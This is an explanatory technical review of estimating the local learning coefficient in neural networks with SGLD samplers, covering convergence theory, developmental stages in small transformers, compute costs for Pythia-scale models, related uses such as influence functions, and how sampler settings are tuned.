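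In this test, however, the experimenters used the known α to set each layer's step size by hand, because the rescaled network would have required prohibitively small steps without preconditioning. If the step sizes match the rescaling exactly, every step on the rescaled network corresponds to a step on the original, apart from the pull towards the starting point, so the estimate should hardly change.

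In a language model, nobody knows the right scales, and the RMSProp rule corrects for them only partly. If a layer's weights become 100 times smaller, their gradients become 100 times larger, and the sampler's moves should shrink by a factor of 100. Because the noise grows with the square root of the step size, this requires a step size 10,000 times smaller, but RMSProp divides it by only 100.

### Gaps in the convergence theory

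The usual convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover deep linear networks, whose loss is a polynomial of degree 2N for N layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly, as it does in these networks with two or more layers.

A single weight with loss w⁴ illustrates the problem. Far enough from the minimum, the gradient is so large that a downhill step lands even farther away on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. With nβ = 72,000 and the step size used for the largest linear networks, this begins at a distance of about 26 from the minimum. A chain that moves about 0.03 from its start in 50,000 steps has practically no chance of getting there, so a short run can still be informative even though the long-run guarantee fails. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem what determines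 the region a chain explores in practice and why the local estimates are accurate.

LLC estimation also uses a constant step size, whereas the convergence results cited in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) are for steps that shrink towards zero. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) analyses the bias that a constant step size causes in SGLD. Minibatch noise adds to this bias, but part of the bias remains at every batch size. In one bound cited there, the bias is proportional to the step size, but the bound assumes that the target distribution is strongly convex, meaning that it has at least some minimum curvature in every direction. The loss of a degenerate network lacks this property.

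*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how a sampler with small steps moves among equally good solutions. It finds that the sampler is pulled towards more degenerate solutions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near them. A long chain might therefore leave the kind of solution it started from and give a lower estimate of the coefficient. The theory requires smooth (analytic) loss functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

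### From linear networks to transformers

Linear networks and language models share an important source of degeneracy. In transformers such as the Pythia models, each attention head contains two matrices (value and output) that affect the result only through their product, as in a two-layer linear network. Both kinds of model can also have low-rank layers, which let other weights vary without changing the result.

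Linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a linear network always equals half the number of independent constraints on the weights near the solution, whereas in general this value is only an upper bound on the LLC. For example, a single weight with loss w⁴ has one constraint, which gives a bound of 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4. Tests on linear networks therefore cannot show whether a sampler gets such cases right. Linear networks also have no attention patterns, normalisation or nonlinear units, which create further degeneracies that depend on the data.

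The linear tests also start from a known minimum, while most language-model checkpoints are not at a minimum. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* followed small linear networks through training and avoided this problem by replacing the correct answers with the network's own outputs at each checkpoint, which made the checkpoint an exact minimum. The networks learned a matrix of rank five in steps of increasing rank, and the estimate rose as the training loss dropped. This is good evidence that the method can detect stages where they exist, but the estimates were made on the modified loss.

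The linear networks in Lau and colleagues' tests can represent the true function exactly, whereas no setting of a language model's weights reproduces the distribution of real text. This makes sampling easier in the tests, because the target outputs contain no noise and every example has zero loss and zero gradient at w*. Minibatch noise therefore vanishes there, and the baseline L(w*) has no error. In a language model, the gradients of individual texts still point in different directions at the best weights, so the bias from minibatch noise can be much larger.

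The settings also differ. In the larger linear networks, γ/nβ, the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount to the estimate, is about 0.000014. At Chen and Murfet's settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it is 30, about two million times higher. Accuracy on the linear networks is therefore weak evidence of how close an estimate for Pythia comes to the true LLC.

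Hitchcock and Hoogland tested two of their samplers, SGLD and preconditioned SGLD, on a small four-layer, attention-only transformer trained on text from the Pile. They estimated refined LLCs for single attention heads throughout training, at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. Preconditioned SGLD gave more consistent curves and fewer loss spikes than plain SGLD, and when the steps were too large it failed outright instead of returning a plausible number. These results favour preconditioning, but they show consistency, not accuracy, because, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* points out, there are no exact values to compare refined transformer estimates with.

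## What have the estimates shown in small transformers?

Researchers studying billion-parameter models look for a pattern that Hoogland and colleagues found in a language model with 3 million parameters. As that model trained, its LLC estimate rose, paused, rose again, fell, rose once more and then roughly levelled off. The pauses divided training into five stages, most of which coincided with a change in what the model could do or in how its attention heads worked.

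### Five stages in a 3-million-parameter language model

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers, which most transformers have. It has 3,355,016 weights and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had already described the structures that form in such models. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. Most of their analysis used every tenth checkpoint, or about 500.

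The estimate at each checkpoint used 20 chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001, γ = 100, nβ = 21.7 and batches of 100 texts. This nβ comes from applying Watanabe's rule to the batch size instead of the dataset size (100/log 100 ≈ 21.7). At these settings, a weight that doesn't affect the loss reaches its full spread within a few dozen steps. The size of the sampled neighbourhood therefore depends on γ, whereas in the largest linear-network tests it depended mainly on chain length. The whole curve took about 200 GPU-hours, over 30 times as long as training the model.

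They also reset the random seed before each estimate, so every checkpoint got the same sequence of batches and the same noise. This makes the curve smoother because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their sampling error, so smoothness alone does not show that the estimates are accurate.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve with a Gaussian process and placed the stage boundaries where its slope was close to zero. At a peak or trough the slope passes through zero, so the boundary goes there. Where the estimate pauses and then continues in the same direction, the slope may not reach zero, so they put the boundary at the flattest point, provided the slope there was below a chosen threshold. These plateaus can be very brief. Hoogland and colleagues use "stage" to mean the transition between two plateaus.

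| Stage | Training steps | LLC estimate | Changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow each token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Starts to use token positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model learns to use repeated patterns in its input |
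| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Roughly level | Converges |

The evidence is clearest for the boundary at step 900. Around this step, the model's predictions come closest to bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Setting the position information to zero barely changes the loss before the boundary but increases it afterwards. The model's predictions of common three- and four-token sequences also begin to improve sharply.

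The induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. This pair of attention heads lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, which records that "urs" came after "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses this record to find "urs" and predict it. Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of attention on random token sequences, where memorised phrases could not help. To measure the effect on real text, they compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th, and the gap in favour of the later token grew during LM4.

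These changes fit the boundaries less closely than the changes at step 900 do. The heads that later become induction heads start to connect with first-layer heads in LM2, and attention to the previous token grows throughout LM3 and LM4. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and they report no comparison with randomly placed boundaries. With enough measures of behaviour, some would probably change near any boundary. The researchers describe the match as rough and the evidence as preliminary.

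The loss curve does not clearly show any of the four boundaries, although a small bump in the loss follows the fall in LM3. The method is attractive mainly because it can reveal changes like these. Someone who knew nothing about induction heads could see from the estimates that something had changed around steps 6,500 and 8,500, and then investigate.

### Do the stages recur?

Hoogland and colleagues trained the model five times with different initial weights and batch orders, and found stages LM1 to LM4 in every run. They used fewer chains for the additional runs. The last stage split further in three of the five runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the split.

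Later runs were less consistent. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports three more seeds with the same architecture and training, and some of these runs had no LM3 because the estimate for the whole model never fell. Even in the original run, the timing and shape of LM3 depended on how the researchers measured it. When they repeated the estimates with several other datasets, the fall came earlier for some (steps 5,500 to 8,000) and flattened out for others. They attribute these differences mainly to a higher nβ of 30, not to the data. They also used a γ of 200 instead of 100 for these estimates.

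This is awkward because the two clearest stage boundaries are the peak in the LLC where LM3 begins and the trough where it ends. Theory also explains LM3 least well. In the Bayesian picture, a model typically moves to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that theory does not yet fully explain these falls.

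A one-layer version of the model also begins to use positions and learn longer sequences at step 900, and its LLC curve has a boundary there too. But its estimate falls between steps 400 and 900, unlike the two-layer model's, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. Because a single attention layer cannot form the two-layer induction circuit, a fall in the estimate does not reliably indicate that the circuit has formed.

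Hoogland and colleagues point out that the small vocabulary may also have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent. With 5,000 tokens, many pairs of adjacent tokens are common enough to learn early. Pythia's vocabulary is about ten times larger, so individual pairs are rarer, and the model may learn them over a longer period without a clear pause at the end.

### Is the estimate just measuring curvature?

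When the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the loss in every direction, the LLC estimate is approximately proportional to the total curvature, minus a correction for any slope, so it is useful to compare the two. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* tracks both through training, measuring total curvature by the trace of the Hessian matrix. The boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 are visible in the total curvature, but the one at 6,500 is not. The total curvature also keeps rising after step 17,000, when the LLC estimate has mostly stopped.

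So the two measures are related but not interchangeable. They could behave differently even if the loss were exactly quadratic, so this does not prove that the sampler detects directions flatter than quadratic. Each direction can add at most about 1/2 to the LLC estimate, however steep it is, whereas total curvature has no such limit. If training made a few steep directions much steeper, total curvature would rise and the LLC estimate would hardly change.

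The measured curvature in the steepest direction peaked at about 5,000. By the formula for a quadratic loss, SGLD becomes unstable at Hoogland and colleagues' settings when the curvature exceeds about 180. The 5,000 figure may be too high, since it was calculated from only three text samples, and the real loss stops being quadratic some distance from the checkpoint. But the steps may still have been too large for the steepest directions during part of training, which would inflate the estimates from that period.

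### Learning regression from examples

Hoogland and colleagues found another sequence of stages in a transformer with 51,717 weights that learns linear regression from the examples in its input. Each input contains pairs of x and y, where y is a hidden vector t multiplied by x, plus noise. Because t changes from one input to the next, the model must infer it from the examples to predict the next y.

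The estimate rose until step 40,000, with a brief plateau near step 1,000. By about step 1,000, the model had learned to answer zero every time, which is the best strategy without using the examples. It then learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the estimate fell, even though performance on typical inputs kept improving. During this period, many of the scaling weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero, so the output no longer depended on some of the other weights. This would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it partly explains the fall, but have not shown that it was a cause.

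All five seeds gave the same five stages with very little variation. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the sampling with new random noise, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2, on a curve that rises above 100. These stages are thus more reproducible than those of the language model. They are also easier to see in the loss curve, which clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

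In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a similar task to test whether the balance between loss and LLC predicts which solution a model learns. They drew t from a fixed list of M vectors. A model can then memorise the list, which gives the lowest possible loss, or use ridge regression, a general method that works for any vector. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 vectors, and one on an unlimited supply.

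Models with up to 128 vectors ended up close to the memorising solution, and those with 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Models with between 16 and 128 vectors first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. For example, the model with 128 vectors did best on vectors outside its list at about step 14,700 of 150,000, and then got worse at them as it specialised in the vectors on its list.

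The free-energy formula predicts such a detour if memorising has a lower loss but a higher LLC than ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues' estimates fit this prediction. The memorising models' estimated LLC increased with the length of the list, and overtook the ridge solution's at around the length where the detour first appeared.

This supports using the estimate to compare two known solutions, but it is weaker evidence about stages of training, because Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models. The estimate for the memorising models also unexpectedly stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 vectors. In the Bayesian theory, memorising should eventually be favoured over ridge regression for any finite list, but the models with the longest lists kept using ridge regression until training ended.

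### Curves for individual attention heads

Refined LLCs, which restrict the sampling to one component or one kind of data, give more detailed results. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies them to all 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The heads' LLC curves start out similar and then diverge during training according to what the heads eventually do. In the second layer, a clustering algorithm given only these curves separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, which memorise common token sequences. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, but several clustering methods gave much the same groups.

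At the end of training, the induction heads had lower estimates than the multigram heads. This fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity, because an induction head follows one simple rule while a multigram head stores many sequences. Among the multigram heads, those that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher estimates.

The two induction heads had almost the same final estimate on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. The researchers therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions got worse the most. For the head with the higher estimate, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than a match found afterwards, because the researchers used the estimates to make a prediction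 that could have failed.

The two heads also developed at different times. Their curves on code peaked several thousand steps apart, and disabling one head at a time confirmed that the other's contribution to in-context learning developed on a schedule matching its curve. In the curve for the whole model, both heads' development falls within a single stage, LM4. A larger model has many more heads, and if they develop at different times, their transitions could add up to a smooth curve.

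The head-level curves also suggest a reason for the fall in LM3. Until about the end of this stage, heads in both layers memorise simple sequences independently. The first-layer heads then begin to forget some of them and support the second-layer heads, which take on harder patterns such as nested brackets. For example, a first-layer head initially helps predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago", and a second-layer head later takes over. In every run, the estimates for the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, even when the estimate for the whole model did not. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* likewise found that the LLC estimate of a small transformer fell as it learned more structured solutions, including ones in which its heads specialised.

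Some of this information is available without a sampler. A simpler test replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measures how much the loss rises. At the end of training, this test ranks the heads in nearly the same order as their LLC estimates, and it usually takes much less compute. The LLC curves separated some heads more clearly, including one of the induction heads, but the replacement test was better at showing that one first-layer head behaved in an unusual way early in training.

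### A test with few clean jumps

An informal experiment described in a 2026 forum post had much less encouraging results. It used the toy model of superposition, the same kind of small network that Chen and colleagues studied, which compresses several features into two dimensions. The experimenter looked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about 25% of 20 seeds showed a clear plateau followed by a jump, even with the same training setup.

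When a clean jump in rank occurred, the LLC estimate was higher there than at random points in the same run. But in a setting where the network keeps two features and no jump occurs, the estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. The estimate also responded only to the jump in rank, although features had emerged well before it, at around step 700.

This is one informal experiment on a tiny network that is not a transformer, so it can't overturn the language-model results. It also tests a different claim from that of Hoogland and colleagues, who rely on where the curve pauses or turns, not on how far it moves. The curve can move far for reasons unrelated to new structure, such as rising curvature. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating any large change in the estimate as a sign of new structure. It also shows that a single run can mislead, since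 three out of four runs would not have produced the textbook curve.

### What would count as the same pattern in a large model?

To show distinct stages of training, a large model's curve would need marked changes separated by plateaus, even brief ones. A rise that gradually slows is not enough, since many quantities change this way during training. Peaks and troughs are the most convincing boundaries because they appear on both ordinary and logarithmic time axes, and finding them doesn't require choosing a threshold. Either kind of boundary should be larger than the sampling noise and should remain under moderate changes in nβ and γ. LM3 only partly meets this standard.

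The pattern should also recur when the model is trained again. Repeating a billion-parameter training run is expensive, but each of the original Pythia sizes comes in two versions, and comparing them is a partial substitute. If a boundary appears in only one version, it may be an accident of that run.

If a boundary in the LLC curve marks a real change in the model, some behaviour or structure should change at the same time. For a fair test, researchers would choose which behaviours or structures to track before looking at the curve, then check whether its boundaries match those changes more closely than randomly placed boundaries do. Induction heads are a good candidate because established tests can detect them. The curve should also provide information that the loss and the total curvature don't, since both are easier to measure.

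Finally, the checkpoints have to be close enough together. The small model's entire training run used about as many tokens as Pythia's first 2,440 steps, which have only 13 public checkpoints. LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed, would correspond to Pythia steps 415 to 830, and only the checkpoint at step 512 falls in that range. If larger models learn on the same schedule, which they may not, most of the stages seen in the small model would be over before the first of Pythia's regular checkpoints, which come every thousand steps.

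## What does an estimate cost at billions of parameters?

One LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. That is very little compute compared with training a language model, but it covers only one checkpoint at one choice of sampler settings. Tracking the LLC over training requires estimates at many checkpoints, and finding usable settings can take many trial runs, so a whole study may take hundreds of times as much compute.

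### Memory

Preconditioned SGLD has to keep four numbers for every weight it varies:

- the weight's current value
- its gradient
- the running average of squared gradients that sets its step size
- its value at the checkpoint, which the localization term needs.

At four bytes per number, each of these sets takes up about 28 GB for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and all four take up about 110 GB. They fit on one H200 and leave about 30 GB for activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. If a batch needs more than that, the program can process it in smaller pieces and add up the gradients. The random noise takes little space because the program can generate it one layer at a time and then discard it.

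Storing each number in two bytes would halve the total. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) used two-byte numbers to time the sampler on Pythia models in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They also saved memory by varying only the attention weights in some experiments, and only the attention and feed-forward weights in others. The other weights then need no gradient, running average or second copy. However, an LLC estimate that varies only some of the weights measures a refined LLC instead of the full one.

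Training with the common optimizer Adam also takes four numbers per weight, since Adam keeps two running averages but no copy of the starting point. By this count, sampling and training need about the same memory. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, says in its review of 2024 that sampling is more memory-intensive than training, but gives no figures. It reports that the usual methods of splitting a model or its data across several GPUs keep sampling manageable.

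### Steps and chains

For Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues ran 4 chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The totals that follow are calculated from these settings and are not published figures.

One estimate takes 4 × 100 sampling steps of 32 × 2,048 tokens each, or about 26 million tokens in total. Pythia's training run used about 300 billion, roughly 11,000 times as many. Each sampling step uses 1/32 as many tokens as a training step, so the 400 sampling steps process as many tokens as 12.5 training steps.

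Urdshals and colleagues used eight more batches to measure the checkpoint's loss, L(w*). These batches need no gradients, so they add less than 1% to the compute. The estimate multiplies any error in L(w*) by nβ, so using more batches here makes it more precise with little extra compute.

The GPU could probably do this work faster. Computing gradients takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 10¹⁸ for the whole estimate. Over 3.5 hours, that averages less than a tenth of the speed Nvidia quotes for 16-bit arithmetic on the H200.

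Estimating the LLC at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours and process about 4 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the number used in training. (Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, because the original training runs appeared unstable after that.) In Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model, the LLC curve took over 30 times as long as the training. Larger models train on far more data, but researchers have not increased the sampling to match, so a curve now takes much less compute relative to training.

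The work is also easy to run in parallel because chains don't depend on each other. A full Pythia-6.9B curve consists of 616 separate jobs of a little under an hour each, so someone with enough GPUs could finish it in an afternoon. But the steps within a chain have to run in order, so longer chains take longer no matter how many GPUs are available.

### Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters

Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if a 70-billion-parameter model needed the same number of steps, one estimate would take about 36 GPU-hours and 154 would take about 5,500. The four numbers per weight would occupy 1,120 GB at four bytes each. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves almost nothing for activations, so the sampler would need either more GPUs or two-byte numbers. Communication between the GPUs would also add time.

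The weakest assumption is that the number of steps stays the same. Between the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, Urdshals and colleagues cut the step size by a factor of ten but kept the chains at 100 steps. A chain with smaller steps needs more of them to cover the same distance. If a 70-billion-parameter model required another tenfold cut, and its weights had to spread just as far, each chain would need about ten times as many steps. One estimate would then take about 360 GPU-hours.

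### The search for settings

To plot the learning coefficient over training, researchers need a step size, an nβ and a γ that work at every checkpoint. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a typical search, for much smaller models of granular materials. The researchers tried combinations of these settings at several checkpoints and looked for one that sampled stably at all of them. They then ran the sampler at every checkpoint and inspected how the loss changed along the chains. When no combination worked, they increased the number of steps or the batch size.

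Kreer and colleagues tested four values of nβ and five of γ on a small image classifier, which makes 20 combinations. Trying three step sizes with each would take 60 runs, and repeating the search at five checkpoints would take 300. The table shows how many GPU-hours such a search would take if every run were as long as a full estimate.

| | 6.9 billion parameters | 70 billion, same number of steps | 70 billion, ten times as many steps |
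|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 3.5 | 36 | 360 |
| 154 checkpoints | 540 | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| Search with 300 runs | 1,050 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

Only the figure of 3.5 hours is published. The others are extrapolations from it. The search would take about twice as many hours as the curve.

In practice, researchers search less thoroughly. Timaeus acknowledges that a naive grid search quickly becomes intractable for large models, and reports that preconditioning made its results much less sensitive to the settings. Urdshals and colleagues used the same nβ and γ for all nine sizes of Pythia they studied, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and adjusted only the step size and, for the larger models, the number of steps. This saves a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how the curves would look at other values of nβ and γ.

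Kreer and colleagues also warn that searches can take most of the total time. Their results for the image classifier were stable across a wide range of settings, as long as they discarded the first 100 draws and the loss along the chain had converged. But the settings did affect their results for the smallest Pythia language model, which has only 14 million parameters.

### How many draws does a large model need?

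In its review of 2024, Timaeus offers the rule of thumb that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. It also claims that the number of draws needed grows far more slowly than the number of parameters, and that even for large models, a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements. The review includes no data to support these claims, so the evidence has to come from published experiments.

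The first claim is plausible as a statement about engineering. Sampling uses much the same operations as training and a similar amount of memory, and researchers have published results from the sampler for models of up to 9 billion parameters. But a chain can run without technical problems and still produce draws far from the localized posterior.

The second claim fits the settings that researchers have chosen. Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 steps per estimate for 3 million parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues used 400 for 6.9 billion. There is also a theoretical reason to expect that large models need few draws. If the sampler works perfectly, one draw's excess loss multiplied by nβ averages λ, with a standard deviation of only √λ. A single draw is then typically off by 10% when λ is 100, but by only 1% when λ is 10,000. The estimate adds up contributions from many directions in weight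 space, and their random errors partly cancel. (Minibatches add further noise, which this calculation leaves out.)

However, this argument applies only once the chain has spread out around the checkpoint, and the number of steps this takes may well grow with model size. Chains that start from the same checkpoint and all stop too early will agree closely but still give the wrong answer, so agreement between chains is weak evidence of accuracy.

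Running a few chains for much longer would show directly whether the estimate changes. At the speed Urdshals and colleagues report, four chains of 10,000 steps on Pythia-6.9B would take about 350 GPU-hours. That is less than a full curve takes, and it would give much better evidence about whether 100 steps are enough.

Timaeus also planned to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. Published work has not reached those sizes. When Ji and colleagues reviewed earlier applications in November 2026, the largest models they named were Pythia-6.9B and a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Timaeus or others may have sampled larger models without publishing the results.

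### Other uses of the same sampler

Several research projects draw weights from the localized posterior to calculate covariances instead of an LLC. A covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together across draws. For example, if the losses on two texts usually rise together when the weights move, the model probably relies on some of the same weights to predict both.

A covariance doesn't involve the checkpoint's own loss, so an error in L(w*) doesn't affect it. These projects also mostly compare covariances with each other, so an error that makes them all too large by the same factor does little harm. An LLC curve requires more accuracy. Its overall level can be wrong, but the error has to stay about the same across checkpoints, or it will distort the curve's shape.

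In another respect, covariances are harder to estimate than the LLC, because the LLC averages over many directions and many texts, while a covariance may concern a single text. With 400 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated losses would typically differ from zero by about 0.05 by chance. Successive draws from a chain are not independent, so the error is usually larger.

A susceptibility measures how part of a model would respond if some piece of data became slightly more common. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) estimated how each attention head in Pythia-14M responds to 780,000 tokens, each in its own context. This requires computing the loss on every token at each draw, so evaluating the data can take far more compute than updating the weights. They found 510 clusters of tokens that drew similar responses, such as the names of closing HTML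 tags or prepositions after passive verbs. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different interpretability method, had found in Pythia-70M.

The largest model in this study had 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters from Pythia-14M remained recognisable in every larger model tested, which suggests that they reflect real patterns in the data. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling may be harder in models with more parameters, but there are other possible explanations, such as larger models responding to more patterns at once.

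Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training example counted for more or less. Kreer and colleagues calculate this from the covariance between the loss on the training example and the loss on the text of interest. They sampled with devinterp, a public code library from Timaeus, on models up to Pythia-2.8B, so the library's preconditioned sampler has worked on a model with billions of parameters.

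A comparison of the sampler with EK-FAC, a leading technique that approximates the curvature of the loss, used 2,000 draws, 400 training texts and 18 queries on a machine with four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, the sampler was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Much of EK-FAC's time goes into a one-time preparation step, so its disadvantage would shrink with more queries.

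Kreer and colleagues tested the accuracy of the predictions by retraining models on random subsets of the data. Their method matched EK-FAC for an image classifier. For Pythia-14M, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the actual results, even with the best settings from a wide search. EK-FAC reached 0.22, and a much simpler comparison of gradients reached 0.20. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

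**Reweighting training data.** The largest model with published results from the sampler is a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained as a reward model. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and this one was biased towards long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers used the sampler to estimate how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs to counteract the bias, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the benchmark's hard questions, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Weighting the pairs by length alone worked far less well, so the improvement did not come only from penalising long answers.

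The same weights also reduced the bias of a 27-billion-parameter model. But Wang and colleagues did not sample that model, so the result is not evidence that the sampler works at that size.

The estimates for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, which are newer than the H200. That is far more than 3.5 hours, and the published settings suggest that most of it went into evaluating losses. The four chains took 12,000 steps in total, with 16 pairs per step, so the sampler computed gradients for 192,000 pairs. Evaluating all 74,508 pairs at each of the 400 draws takes about 30 million evaluations. Even if a gradient takes three times as much computation as an evaluation, the gradients account for only about 2% of the work, or 40 GPU-hours.

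Wang and colleagues concede that they have little theoretical control over how closely their draws follow the localized posterior. Still, the improvement after retraining is good evidence that the draws contain information about which training pairs matter. That improvement would not depend on an accurate absolute LLC. If every estimated response were too large by a factor of two, only the strength of the reweighting would change, and they chose that strength by trial and error.

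## How far do the estimates depend on the sampler's settings?

An LLC estimate depends partly on the sampler's settings: the step size s, the localization strength γ, the inverse temperature nβ, the length of the chains and their burn-in, and the batch size. Most of these settings can also make the chain fail.

### What each setting does

If the step size is far too small, the chain hardly leaves the checkpoint. Cullen and colleagues describe such a chain as frozen, with an estimate near zero. If the step size is too large, the loss diverges. Step size and chain length have to be judged together because their product determines how far the noise can carry a weight in a flat direction. *Patterning* (2026), which applied the sampler to language models, cut the step size about threefold and raised the number of draws by the same factor. It describes the result as the same process at a finer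 time resolution.

Advice on γ varies. For troublesome chains, Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10, because a stronger pull can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. In the tuning guide appended to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues suggest making γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape to a better optimum. Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler on a single trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at each step size, so the choice of γ mattered throughout the range they tested. The soft-count formula may explain this. A direction counts substantially only if its curvature is around γ/nβ or higher, so if a network has directions of every curvature from tiny to huge, changing γ always changes how many count.

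Raising nβ lowers the same threshold but requires smaller steps. Hoogland and colleagues explain that Watanabe's rule gives such a high nβ for a large dataset that the gradient eventually dominates the injected noise. Random differences between batches make this worse. The variance they add at each step, relative to the injected noise, is proportional to s(nβ)², so keeping that ratio constant when nβ doubles requires a quarter of the step size or four times the batch size. If nβ is high and γ is low, the chain mostly continues the model's training.

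The batch size itself seems to matter less. In their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect over the range they tried, whether they measured the loss on the batch used for the gradient or on a fresh one. But they derive nβ from the batch size, so under their rule changing the batch size still changes the estimate. Cutting the batch size from 100 to 32 would lower nβ from 21.7 to 9.2.

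The best evidence at scale on chain length and burn-in comes from Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues ran chains of 160 updates on single attention heads and feed-forward layers, then estimated the coefficient once from the average loss over all the updates and once from the average over only the last 60. Among estimates above 0.1, the median ratio of the second estimate to the first was 1.89. The ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. However, in 90.5% of cases the loss was still rising during the last 60 updates, so neither average had converged.

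Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD here, so the settling time can be calculated from their settings. For an attention head, with s = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.012, a weight that doesn't affect the loss needs about 6.7 million steps to reach its full spread. They therefore treat these estimates as responses to a run of finite length. Rankings can be stable even when the chains have not come close to the localized posterior.

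### How researchers choose the settings

Most researchers tune the sampler's settings with a grid search and judge each combination by its loss trace, a plot of the loss against the step number. Ideally, they find a range of settings over which the estimate barely changes.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a healthy loss trace as one that climbs above the checkpoint's value, levels off, and fluctuates randomly around a stable mean. The researchers reject settings that produce large spikes, strong correlation between successive values, a loss that never levels off, or separate chains that level off at different heights. For a model with 14.8 million weights, they chose 12 chains of 10,240 steps and discarded the first 95% of each. Urdshals and colleagues used 4 chains of 200 steps for Pythia-14M, which is about the same size.

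Hoogland and colleagues also plot the running estimate along each chain. These plots reveal three common failures: an estimate that explodes, one that is still rising when the chain ends, and one that falls because the chain has moved to a better optimum.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) uses numerical tests instead of visual inspection. It tries five step sizes with five values of γ, and accepts a combination only if the chains pass two checks. The Gelman–Rubin statistic must be at most 1.10; it compares the spread between chains with the spread within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. Each chain must also contain the equivalent of at least 25 independent draws. An estimate takes 4,400 steps, and a run about nine times as long is used to check that the estimate has stopped growing. Estimates that fail are flagged as unfit to support a claim.

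Another approach is to calibrate the settings on a network whose exact LLC is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down its settings this way, using a deep linear network. When it varied nβ, γ and the step size on a toy model, its influence measurements changed smoothly, so they did not depend on one exact combination.

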